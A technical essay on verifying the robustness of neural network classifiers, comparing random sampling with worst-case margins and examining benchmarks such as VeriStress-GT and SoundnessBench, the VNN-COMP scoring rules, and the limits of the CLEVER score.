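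Equal weights are the extreme case, but ordinary weights give similar results. If the weight vector points in a random direction, a result by Franceschi and colleagues implies that d_eff approaches 2d/π, or about 64% of the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, d_eff is about 1,956, and a million random corners would reach 11% of the drop, compared with 9% for equal weights.

The formula also connects two components of the Difficulty Profile. If the margin were linear on the seven oval21 instances for which Troxell and colleagues report a d_eff above 1,000, a million random corners would find at most about 15% of the drop, and a thousand at most about 10%. So M̂ is likely to be most misleading on the instances that a high d_eff marks as difficult. The profile already requires gradients, so it would take very little extra computation to use one for a signed step from x₀ and run the network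 once at the resulting corner. In the linear case, this would give M* exactly.

### When there are only a few inputs

With five inputs, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the box has 32 corners, and a random corner is the worst one with probability 1/32. The chance that 150 random corners all miss it is (31/32)¹⁵⁰, or about 0.9%, so sampling 150 corners finds the exact minimum of a linear margin about 99% of the time. Checking all 32 corners takes fewer evaluations and always finds the minimum.

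In five dimensions, uniform samples come fairly close to the corner but never quite reach it. With equal weights, the largest drop among 150 samples averages about 65% of the drop at the corner, and among a million samples about 94%. The choice between uniform and corner sampling matters a great deal here when samples are few.

The number of corners doubles with each extra input. At 20 inputs there are 1,048,576, and a million random corners have about a 61% chance of including the worst one. At 3,072 inputs there are about 10⁹²⁵ corners. Experience with sampling on small control networks is therefore a poor guide to image classifiers.

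### Random noise against worst-case noise

Research on random noise usually compares distances instead of margins, measuring how many times larger random noise must be than the worst-case perturbation before the classifier errs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that, for linear classifiers, this ratio grows as √d when distance is measured in a straight line. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, so a step along it lowers the margin only about 1/√d times as fast as a step directly against w. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers with sufficiently flat decision boundaries.

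For noise drawn uniformly from a box, Franceschi and colleagues prove that the ratio is on the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which equals √d_eff. In the example, ε must reach about 0.72 before the classifier misclassifies 1.5% of uniform samples, on a scale where the darkest and brightest possible pixels differ by 1. That is 44 times the robustness radius. A million uniform samples would usually contain no counterexample until ε reached about 0.32, about 20 times the radius.

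Fawzi and colleagues also considered a partly random search, which picks k random directions and finds the smallest harmful perturbation that combines them. This perturbation is about √(d/k) times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation in any direction, so setting k to 1% of d is enough to bring the ratio down to about 10.

Applied to the linear example in a Euclidean ball, this result shows that the best combination of 24 random directions lowers the margin by about as much as the best of a million random points. Measuring the slopes along 24 directions takes 25 runs of the classifier, and evaluating the chosen point takes one more. With 3,073 runs, one at x₀ and one for each coordinate, a program can recover m and all the weights, and hence M*, without access to the gradient. A million random samples contain the same information many times over, but M̂ keeps only the smallest margin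 among them.

### Networks that are nearly linear

Real networks are not linear, but the gap between M̂ and M* can persist even when the margin is substantially nonlinear. Suppose the margin differs from m + w·δ by at most r anywhere in the ball. Then each sampled margin is at most r lower than in the linear model, and the margin at the linear model's worst corner is at most r higher, so the gap shrinks by at most 2r. With r = 20 in the example, the smallest margin among a million random corners would still be at least 21.5 on average, while M* would be −26.4 or lower.

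The margin of a linear classifier with several classes also changes slope wherever the runner-up class changes. With ten classes, the margin is the smallest of nine linear functions, so each sample has nine chances to come out low. Even if all nine functions started at 50 and had weights of ±1, the lowest margin in a million samples would be no lower on average than the lowest of about nine million draws from one function. Using nine million draws raises c_N from 4.86 to 5.28 and lowers the corner estimate from 41.5 to no less than about 40.8.

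For trained networks, a small r is an assumption that needs checking. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by dividing lines through the input space into the pieces on which a network is exactly linear. An image and its signed-gradient counterpart lay on different pieces, and the pieces were significantly denser along the signed-gradient direction than along random ones. Random samples may therefore make a network look more linear than it is on the way to the worst corner. The paper treats this as refuting Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise from linearity. However, the density of pieces measures how often the slope changes, not by how much, so a network with many slight changes in slope can still be nearly linear.

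Measured distances suggest that flat boundaries are often a good approximation. Fawzi and colleagues tested their √(d/k) rule on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. The measured ratios averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even when the search used only 1% of the dimensions. They did not test single random directions, for which the theory requires a much flatter boundary. Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise on a large network called VGG-19, using 200 images. Using a constant fitted to a linear digit classifier, they accurately predicted how much noise VGG-19 would tolerate. Both studies had to estimate the deep networks' worst-case distances with an optimisation procedure.

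Sutton and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the way M̂ is computed. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images, and used a gradient attack to find a small perturbation that caused an error for about 90% of the test images. Around each of these images they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a Euclidean ball. When the ball's radius was twice the length of the attack's perturbation, at least one sample caused an error for only 0.17% of the images. The figure was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

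The last figure, 41%, is much higher than a flat boundary would allow. At ten times the distance, the bound by Sutton and colleagues gives each sample about a one in ten million chance of causing an error, so 2,000 samples should almost never cause one. The boundaries may curve towards the image at that range, or the attack may have overestimated the distance to them. Even if the boundaries were flat, overestimating every distance by a factor of about 1.6 would explain the 41%. On ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values, samples at ten times the attack's length caused an error for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images with one network and 1.4% with another.

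Training with random noise fails in a similar way. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of signed-gradient examples. The error rate was 90.4% after training with uniform noise and 86.2% after training with random corners. Training a larger version on signed-gradient examples reduced it to 17.9%. They explain that noise with zero mean has, on average, no component along the gradient, so it often has almost no effect on how hard an input is to classify.

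## Networks built so that the worst case is known

A formula gives the true minimum, M*, for a linear classifier, but nobody knows it for most trained networks, so even verifiers are hard to grade. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the field's annual contest, whose organisers generally do not know in advance which instances are robust. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample. A false claim of robustness therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

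VeriStress-GT starts from types of network that have a short proof of robustness, then chooses weights that make the proof hard for a verifier to find. In some of its nine network families, the proof also gives the value and location of M*, so we can calculate how far M̂ would lie above M*.

### Corner networks

In this family the correct class always scores 0, and each rival class k scores h_k(x) − β_k, where β_k is a constant and h_k is a sum of hinges. A hinge is a function max(0, a·x + b), which is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises at a constant slope on the other. Sums of hinges are convex (they curve upwards), so the margin over each rival, β_k − h_k(x), is concave (it curves downwards). The smallest of several concave functions is also concave.

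A concave margin has its minimum at a corner of the ball. If one coordinate of a point varies while the others stay fixed, the margin is at least as low at one end of that coordinate's range as anywhere between the two ends. Moving each coordinate in turn to such an end therefore reaches a corner without raising the margin at any step. Troxell and colleagues set β_k to a chosen constant γ plus the largest value of h_k at any corner, which makes M* exactly γ.

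With 100 active inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰. Suppose that there is a single hinge, centred so that it starts to rise at x₀, and that its 100 weights all have the same size. Writing w for the weights and δ for the perturbation, the margin is

μ(x₀ + δ) = γ + ε‖w‖₁ − max(0, w·δ).

On the half of the ball where w·δ is positive, the network's margin is the linear margin from the previous section, with an effective gradient dimension of 100. The best of 10,000 random corners reaches about 38% of the worst-case drop in margin, and the best of 10,000 uniform samples reaches about 22%.

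The corner instances in the study have ε = 0.2, and the sum of a hinge's absolute weights ranges from 0.0001 to 1,000,000. Take γ = 0.001. If every weight is 1, the sum is 100 and the margin at x₀ is 20.001. Random corners would then give an M̂ of about 12.4, although the true slack M* is 0.001. M̂ would be about 124,000 at the largest sum and about 0.00101 at the smallest. M* would be the same in every case, so M̂ would mainly reflect the slope the designer chose.

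For one hinge, the signs of the weights identify the worst corner. The study uses 16 to 4,096 hinges, and when they point in different directions, no such shortcut exists in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that naive enumeration is essentially the best method for verifying ReLU networks, given a standard assumption about how long hard logic problems take. Sampling finds a larger share of the drop in the margin when there are many hinges, because almost every corner activates about half of them. With 4,096 centred hinges whose weights are randomly +1 or −1, the best of 10,000 random corners lowers the margin by about 3,550. But the corner that follows the signs of the summed weights lowers it by about 3,800, so M̂ is at least 250 too high.

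These calculations may not describe the corner instances that Troxell and colleagues ran. With one centred hinge, about half of the samples would have the gradient −w and the rest a gradient of zero, so the average d_eff would be near 50. But this family had the near-zero d_eff mentioned earlier, and they found only one distinct gradient in it after rounding. A centred hinge could explain the low d_eff only if it were very flat. A likelier explanation is that the hinges switch on only near certain corners, where random samples rarely fall. Sampling would then do even worse, because a concave function is at its maximum wherever its gradient is zero. If the gradient were zero at every sample, M̂ would be the *highest* margin in the ball.

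M* is also somewhat uncertain. Setting β_k requires the largest value of h_k over all corners, and no program can enumerate 10³⁰ of them. A program could instead use fewer active inputs or replace the maximum with an upper bound. An upper bound keeps the proof of robustness valid but can leave M* far above γ. Applying the one-hinge figures to the released instances requires first checking in the code where the hinges lie and how it sets β_k.

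### Paired-activation networks

The MEAP family (for "mutually exclusive activation patterns") has its minimum at the opposite extreme, in the centre of the ball. Its units come in pairs. Pair p has a weight vector w_p and a positive constant γ_p, and its two units receive the inputs

γ_p + w_p·(x − x₀) and γ_p − w_p·(x − x₀).

These add up to 2γ_p, so at least one of them is positive. The network applies a ReLU to each and keeps the larger result, which is γ_p + |w_p·(x − x₀)|. The correct class's score is the smallest of these values over all pairs, and every other class scores 0. Hence

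μ(x) = min over p of ( γ_p + |w_p·(x − x₀)| ).

An absolute value is never negative, so the margin is never below γ, the smallest of the γ_p. At x₀ every absolute value is zero, so the margin is exactly γ. Therefore M* = γ, and running the network once at x₀ gives this value.

Verification is harder when γ_p is less than ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because each unit of the pair can then be off somewhere in the ball. A relaxation that treats the two units separately allows both to be off at once, which never happens in the real network.

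A sampler that draws only from the surface of the ball never evaluates x₀. How much this matters depends on the weights, because the margin also equals γ wherever w_p·(x − x₀) is zero for the pair with the smallest constant. These points form a flat slice through x₀ that extends to the surface. Suppose that this pair has γ_p = 0.00001 and 100 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, that ε is 0.5, and that the other pairs have much larger constants. A typical random corner then has a margin of about 4, but the lowest of 10,000 averages about 0.0006, since some corners fall very near the slice. That is close to M* in absolute terms, but more than 60 times as large. With uniform samples, the lowest margin averages about 0.0004.

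If only one coordinate has a nonzero weight, every corner has the same margin, γ + ε|w|, so corner sampling fails completely and drawing more corners never lowers M̂. For a linear classifier, this was the easiest case, where random corners find the minimum almost at once.

No single sampling bias suits both kinds of network. Sampling the corners and x₀ would work for these two examples, and including x₀ takes no extra computation because the program already runs the network there to confirm the class. But a designer could replace x₀ in the pair formulas with any other point c of the ball. The network would be just as robust, but its minimum would move to a slice through c, and that slice may contain neither x₀ nor any corner.

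In the deep contractive family, where the samples fall can matter much less. Each of the network's D convolutional blocks multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most λ, so the margin can change within the ball by at most a constant times λ^D · ε. If the samples include x₀, M̂ exceeds M* by no more than that amount. At the study's strongest setting, with ten blocks and λ = 0.7, λ^D is 0.028. With two blocks and λ = 0.98, it is 0.96, which limits the error very little.

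The construction of the paired-bias family gives a lower bound on M* but not its value. The margin is a constant Γ plus an average of terms, each between 0 and twice a chosen width, so M* is at least Γ. If Γ is 0.001, the width is 0.1 and M̂ is 0.1, then M* could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1.

### Polynomial networks

The networks in the polynomial family have two classes and one hidden layer, in which each unit raises its weighted sum to a fixed power, so the margin is a polynomial in the inputs. Its minimum over a box has no simple formula, so the designer starts from a known point on the decision boundary and builds the ball next to it.

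To find a boundary point, the program draws a random straight line through the input space. Along the line the margin is a polynomial in one variable, and each real root is a point p where the margin is zero. The program discards p if the gradient there is zero. Otherwise it moves every coordinate by 0.02 in the direction that raises the margin, and takes the result as x₀:

x₀ = p + 0.02 · sign(∇μ(p)), ε = 0.02 − g.

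Here g is the gap between p and the ball. The point of the ball nearest to p is the corner x₀ − ε · sign(∇μ(p)). If the margin is nearly linear at this scale, the minimum is at that corner, and M* is about g‖∇μ(p)‖₁. The margin at x₀ is about 0.02‖∇μ(p)‖₁.

Changing g would have little effect on the margin found by random sampling. With 100 inputs and a gradient in a random direction, 10,000 random corners find about 48% of the drop. M̂ is then about 2.6 times M* at g = 0.005 and about 100 times M* at g = 0.0001. Reducing g from the first value to the second divides M* by 50 but lowers M̂ by less than a fifth. Yet in the experiment described earlier, the same reduction made α,β-CROWN time out on most instances.

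Placing one boundary point outside the ball does not make the network robust, because another branch of the boundary might enter the ball. For example, let μ(x) = x(0.03 − x), which has roots at 0 and 0.03. If the program finds the root at 0, it sets x₀ = 0.02. With g = 0.005, the ball runs from 0.005 to 0.035. The root at 0 is outside the ball, but the root at 0.03 is inside, so every input in the ball from 0.03 upwards is a counterexample.

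### A label that rests on a search

To rule out other branches, Troxell and colleagues search the ball for the smallest value of μ(x)², which is zero exactly when the ball contains a boundary point. They run L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimiser for problems with limits on each coordinate, from 50 random starting points for up to 500 iterations each. If the smallest value found is below 10⁻⁶, meaning a margin within 0.001 of zero, they discard the candidate. Otherwise they label it robust.

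That label is based on a search that found nothing. Each run can end in a local minimum, so the smallest value found is, like M̂, only an upper bound. Fifty uniform random starts miss another branch about 8% of the time if the starting points that lead to it fill 5% of the ball, and about 60% of the time if they fill 1%. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100 would make the check accept some candidates it now discards.

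Troxell and colleagues call the absence of any boundary point in the ball "the mathematical certificate for robustness" and say they check for this numerically in their experiments. But elsewhere they describe all 225 of their instances as containing analytic proofs, which is too strong for the 22 polynomial ones. This probably matters little in practice, since α,β-CROWN certified 16 of the 22. For the other six, the numerical check is the only evidence of robustness.

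SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, reached its verdicts in much the same way. It spreads samples evenly over the ball, refines the most promising ones with optimisers such as L-BFGS-B, and can declare a network robust when the output ranges it finds contain no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so such guesses gain points on average only if more than 15 in 16 are right.

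*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) gives an exact check for polynomial networks. The check solves the equations that the boundary point nearest to x₀ must satisfy, using homotopy continuation to find all their isolated solutions. Homotopy continuation starts from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually changes it into the system of interest, and tracks each solution along the way. The robustness radius is the distance from x₀ to the closest real solution. The check uses straight-line distance, but it could still certify a box by certifying a ball that contains it.

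The difficulty is the number of solutions to track. For typical weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and power k has

k · (1 + (k − 1) + (k − 1)² + … + (k − 1)^(m−1))

of them, where m is the number of inputs or of hidden units, whichever is smaller. Most are complex numbers that correspond to no actual input, but the method has to follow them all. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are 200 solutions when the power is 2 and about 3 × 10⁹⁵ when it is 10. Only one of the 22 polynomial instances uses a power of 2, and for each of the others the formula gives more than 10⁴⁷.

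## Networks with planted counterexamples that searches miss

Troxell and colleagues labelled their polynomial networks robust because 50 runs of an optimiser found no boundary point in the ball. SoundnessBench shows that such a label can be wrong even after a much longer search. For this benchmark, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to misclassify one chosen point in a perturbation ball and to resist attack everywhere else in it. They then attacked each ball and kept the cases in which every attack failed to find a misclassified point. M* is still known to be zero or negative in these cases, because the network misclassifies the chosen point.

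### Training a network to hide a mistake

Each network distinguishes two classes and has 10, 25 or 75 inputs. Zhou and colleagues drew 20 original inputs at random, gave each a random label, and made sure that the balls around them, of radius ε = 0.2 or 0.5, did not overlap. In ten of the balls, they chose a point for the network to misclassify. Every coordinate of this point differs from the original by between 0.98ε and ε, so the point lies close to a corner of the ball. They planted nothing in the other ten balls, so that developers of verifiers could not assume that every instance had a counterexample.

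Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first applies to the planted points c₁, …, c₁₀:

(1/10) · Σ max(0, μ(cᵢ) + 0.01).

A planted point with a margin of 0.3 adds 0.31 to the sum, one with a margin of −0.004 adds 0.006, and one with a margin of −0.01 or lower adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the margin only slightly below zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, instead keeps falling as the wrong class's lead grows. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead made the planted points easier for attacks to find, probably because a deeper dip in the margin with the same slope is also wider, so more of an attack's paths run into it.

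The second loss trains the network to resist attacks. In each of 5,000 training rounds, a gradient attack searches for a harmful perturbation of each original input. Ordinary adversarial training would then train the network only on the new perturbations. Here that often made the network fail on perturbations from earlier rounds, because the planted mistakes pull the training in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues therefore stored each input's perturbations from the last 300 rounds and averaged the cross-entropy loss over all of them.

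Both techniques were tested on a network with one convolutional layer, trained five times in each setting. The table gives the average number of planted counterexamples, out of ten, that attacks failed to find.

| Inputs | ε | No cap | Cap, window of 1 | Cap, window of 10 | Cap, window of 100 | Cap, window of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 75 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
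| 25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The full benchmark has 26 networks of nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process images with attention layers. All 260 planted points, ten in each network, ended up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Zhou and colleagues counted a counterexample as hidden only if neither of two searches found a failure anywhere in its ball. The searches were projected gradient descent, with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each, and AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack. After both searches, 206 counterexamples were still hidden. Twenty-two networks had at least seven hidden counterexamples each, and the other four had four, one, one and none.

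### Why the searches miss

For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified input. The mean was 0.00026 for a convolutional network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, and 0.00073 for a vision transformer with 75 inputs and ε = 0.2.

Take a cube around a planted point of the first network that extends 0.00026 in each direction. Its share of the ball is

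(0.00026/0.5)²⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁸².

If the network failed only inside this cube, a billion uniform samples would find a counterexample with probability about 10⁻⁷³. For the vision transformer, the cube fills about 10⁻¹⁸³ of the ball. The planted points may differ greatly from one another, but not enough to change the conclusion. Even if one of the ten points accounted for the whole mean, it would lie only 0.0026 from a correctly classified input, and its cube would fill about 10⁻⁵⁷ of the ball.

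The region in which the network fails may be much larger than the cube, because the distance shows only where its nearest side is, and it could extend far in other directions. Its size does have a rough upper limit, since each of the 1,000 attack runs began at a random point. If the network failed on 1% of the ball, the chance that no run began at a counterexample would be about 1 in 23,000. The true share lies between the cube's share and roughly 1%, and the published distances do not narrow that range.

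Boundary-biased sampling can still miss the planted points in these networks, even though they lie near corners. In the first network, a sampler that copied the recipe for planting, moving each coordinate up or down at random by between 0.98ε and ε, would land in the cube with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. A program could check all 2²⁵ corners (about 34 million) in a reasonable time, but the network may well classify even the corner nearest a planted point correctly. The planted point typically lies about 0.0096 from that corner, which is 37 times its mean distance from a correct input.

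The dips need not be very steep. If the margin at a planted point is −0.01 and rises to zero within 0.00026, the slope is about 38 per unit of distance. A linear margin with 25 weights of about 1.5 has the same slope. The failing region can be this narrow with ordinary weights because the cap on the first loss keeps the dip shallow.

Random samples also missed the counterexamples of the earlier linear classifier, but a single step along the gradient found the worst corner. A gradient attack can find a tiny target from far away if the slope leads towards it. In SoundnessBench, training worked against such slopes. Whenever an attack reached a failing point, the second loss raised the margin there, and the point stayed in the training data for the next 300 rounds. The bump argument in the first section hid counterexamples in a similar way by editing a network's scores directly, but only from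 a list of samples fixed in advance. The SoundnessBench counterexamples also stayed hidden from new random starts and from attack methods not used in training.

### What the benchmark exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the networks, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Any claim that a ball containing a planted counterexample is robust must be false.

α,β-CROWN, which some of the benchmark's creators help to develop, made ten such claims in one of its two configurations, and so did NeuralSAT. All ten concerned two networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a small window over an image and outputs the average inside it. Both verifiers compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. In these networks it did not, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have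 since fixed the error with the help of the test cases. Comparing the two verifiers with each other would not have revealed the problem, because both relied on the faulty code.

The 2023 version of Marabou missed 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples in three other networks, two of them vision transformers, and falsely claimed robustness in those cases. Its developers suspect a fault in how Marabou works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither supports the vision transformers.

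A faulty verifier can also pass the test because it is slow. Zhou and colleagues inserted an error into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrank the ball and the ranges computed inside the network. Shrinking the ball by slightly more than 2% is enough to exclude every planted point, but on the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only at a shrinkage of 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. With smaller errors, the verifiers probably ran out of time before reaching a wrong answer. Passing SoundnessBench is therefore much weaker evidence that a verifier is sound than failing it is evidence of a fault.

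### How a competition treats an unresolved instance

Marabou's fault had already affected VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verifiers. In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team submitted a benchmark of vision transformers, and Marabou labelled every instance robust. No other entrant found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

In the contest, only a valid counterexample can refute a claim of robustness. An instance stays unresolved if no tool settles it, but if no search finds a counterexample, one entrant's claim is enough for the instance to count as robust.

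The choice of instances can make this worse. For the vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team discarded images for which a gradient attack with 1,000 starts found a counterexample, along with images that a simple relaxation could easily certify, according to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). This keeps the benchmark difficult but, as the team warns, removes the instances most likely to expose a false proof. In 2026 a verifier called ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances in this benchmark robust, while the next-best verifier proved 123, according to Ladner and colleagues. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the results would look the same if some were false and nobody had found a counterexample.

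The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 contest. All 50 instances had counterexamples, so every claim of robustness was wrong. NeuralSAT made 12 such claims, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, made 18. The organisers published two sets of scores because rounding can differ between computers, so an input that fails on one may narrowly pass on another. For the first set, they allowed no numerical error when they reran a counterexample, and they counted the 30 false proofs as correct. For the second, they allowed an error of one millionth and counted the same proofs as errors. NeuralSAT's total on the benchmark went from 420 to −1,500, and CORA's from 180 to −2,700.

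α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to all 50 instances in both sets of scores, so contradictory answers to the same question earned credit in the strict set. This also happened with ordinary image classifiers on a benchmark of 200 colour photographs. One verifier received credit for 190 proofs in the strict scores and another for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances counted as both robust and not robust.

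The organisers could have checked each SoundnessBench claim against the planted counterexample. If the contest's networks follow the original recipe, the margin at that point is about −0.01, so a rounding error of one millionth would make no difference. Kaulen and colleagues list using known answers as an idea for future contests, and Ladner and colleagues list it again a year later.

Under rules introduced in the 2026 contest, a tool earns points for finding an input whose outputs meet the conditions for a failure exactly, and that input can also be used to refute another tool's proof. If the outputs meet the conditions only within an allowance of 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the input can't be used to refute a proof. Ladner and colleagues explain that the earlier tolerance changed the problem, because a network can be robust under the exact conditions and fail under the relaxed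 ones. The new rule avoids penalising a correct proof, but a false proof can go unrefuted if the only known counterexamples are borderline.

A new version of SoundnessBench in that contest had 60 instances, only some of them with planted counterexamples. Five verifiers each proved 14 instances robust. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had supplied the benchmark, found counterexamples for 45, and a newer verifier called Vibecheck found them for 39. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches only with a gradient attack, found none. Programs that combine attacks with a systematic division of the problem may therefore find counterexamples that a standard attack misses. In the original benchmark, verifiers also found a few of the hidden counterexamples but missed most of them.

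### Would a small sampled minimum have given a warning?

Zhou and colleagues do not report M̂ for their networks, so nobody knows whether it was unusually small in the balls with planted counterexamples. One reason to doubt that it was is that the second loss rewards large margins at the points that attacks find, whether or not the ball contains a planted point. Another is that a dip in the margin can be too narrow for the samples to land in. Suppose the margin is 1 in most of the ball and falls to −0.01 at the planted point with a slope of 38 in every direction. The dip then extends about 0.027 from the planted point. In the network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, that is about 10⁻³² of the ball, so M̂ would almost certainly be 1. A real dip could be much wider, in which case M̂ might be lower.

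The benchmark would allow a fair test of whether M̂ tends to be lower in balls that contain a counterexample. Each network has balls with and without a planted counterexample, all with the same ε and scale of scores, so their values of M̂ would be comparable if a researcher drew the same number of samples from each. Of the unplanted balls, the comparison should include only those that a sound verifier has proved robust, because the others might contain counterexamples that nobody planted. Attacks found no counterexample in any of the 260 unplanted balls, but in the networks with three convolutional layers no verifier proved more than 20% of them robust.

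Even a clear result would apply mainly to networks like these, which are small, use random data and labels, and were deliberately trained to hide mistakes. They prove that a network can fail in a ball where long searches find nothing, but the figure of 206 does not measure how often this happens in networks trained for ordinary purposes. Ordinary adversarial training, with a window of 1, hid none of the planted points in 20 training runs, which suggests that hiding a mistake at a chosen place takes deliberate effort. But an attack can also miss a mistake that nobody planted, as one did on Gowal and colleagues' image of an eight.

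## The CLEVER score: estimating a safe distance from sampled gradients

Random sampling and attacks give only upper bounds on M*. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to use samples to get a lower bound on the distance from the original input to the nearest counterexample. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses sampled gradients instead of sampled margins. It needs no attack, and they could compute it for image classifiers far too large for exact methods.

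### From a slope to a distance

Let g_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of the correct class over one rival class j, and let L_j be the largest rate at which this lead can change per unit of distance, anywhere within R of x₀. As in the single-sample bound of the first section, the lead stays positive within R for any perturbation smaller than g_j(x₀)/L_j. Taking the smallest such distance over all rivals gives

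robustness radius ≥ min over j of min( g_j(x₀)/L_j , R ).

The cap at R is necessary because L_j limits the slope only within distance R of the input. A user can also compute the score for a single rival class and compare it with the result of an attack that aims for that class.

Computing the lead g_j(x₀) takes one run of the network, but L_j is the size of the largest gradient anywhere in the ball. The size of a gradient is the sum of its absolute entries if distance means the largest change in any coordinate, and its Euclidean length if distance means straight-line distance.

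For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single sampled gradient gives the exact robustness radius. In the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates, the smallest of a million sampled margins was still far above the true minimum. A gradient is more informative because it contains the slope in every direction from a point, while a sampled margin depends on a single direction.

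Weng and colleagues also tested an older method, which Wood and Zhang published in 1996 for functions of one variable. It estimates L from the slopes between pairs of sampled points. For a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits, the method gave an average safe distance of 9.6, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 2.0. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points rarely runs close to the steepest direction.

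When the gradient varies across the ball, the largest sampled gradient can be smaller than L_j but not larger. Dividing by it can therefore overestimate the safe distance, which is again an error in the unsafe direction. Weng and colleagues tried to correct this error with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

### Extrapolating to the largest slope

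For one rival class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R = 5, compute the gradient of g_j at each, and keep the size of the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood.
4. Use the upper endpoint of the fitted distribution as L_j.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a maximum is at most y as

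G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

The parameter b sets the scale, c sets the shape, and a is the endpoint, which no value can exceed. The fitted a is at least as large as the largest gradient in the sample, because a smaller a would make the data impossible. Its distance above that gradient depends on how the maxima become sparser towards the top of their range.

The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the distribution of batch maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limit as the batches grow, and that limit is not a single point, then it must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. Weng and colleagues chose reverse Weibull because gradients in the ball cannot exceed L_j, and it is the only family of the three with a finite upper endpoint.

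Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a proposed distribution. For every network and setting, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution on at least 93% of the images, and usually on more than 99%. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 to 8.9 seconds for the three largest networks, so 500 batches would take 24 to 74 minutes. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score, and they suggest doubling the number of batches until the score settles. A settled score can still be wrong, as with the linear classifier, where M̂ barely changed from run to run.

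### Why the fitted endpoint can fall short

The theorem only applies if the limit exists, and for ReLU networks it does not. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the size of the gradient takes only finitely many values in the ball. The same holds for deeper ReLU networks, because they also consist of finitely many linear pieces. If the batches were large enough to include the steepest piece nearly every time, almost all the maxima would equal L_j, and no rescaling would give them a reverse Weibull distribution. Even for smooth networks, a bounded quantity can have a Gumbel limit instead.

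Passing the test of fit does not guarantee that the estimated endpoint is accurate, because the test only compares the curve with the maxima already sampled, and the endpoint lies beyond all of them. The standard version of the test also accepts poor fits too easily when researchers use the same data to fit the curve and to test it.

A steep region may also be too small for the samples to find. If it fills one part in a hundred million of the ball, 512,000 samples miss it more than 99% of the time, and the maxima are then unaffected by it. The bump from the first section shows that no statistical method applied to the samples can fix this. The bump is zero around every sample, so adding it changes neither the sampled margins nor the sampled gradients. The CLEVER score therefore stays the same, even though the bump can create a counterexample well within the supposedly safe distance.

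A radius of 5 makes the problem worse in high dimensions. With 3,072 coordinates and straight-line distance, only about one part in 10²⁷ of the ball lies within 4.9 of its centre. Almost every sampled gradient therefore comes from a point at least 4.9 away, although attacks on the networks for CIFAR-10 photographs found errors at average distances of 2.1 or less. If a network is steeper near real images than far from them, the samples will miss those steeper slopes.

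*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* measured such errors by comparing several estimates with the results of an exact method published in 2020. For small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low on average, which makes the calculated distance 59% too long. The largest gradient at randomly chosen points was 42% too low, so extrapolation removed little of the error. For networks with ten inputs, trained on artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, which is a safe error because it makes the calculated distance too short. The fit can therefore err in either direction, and the user cannot tell which.

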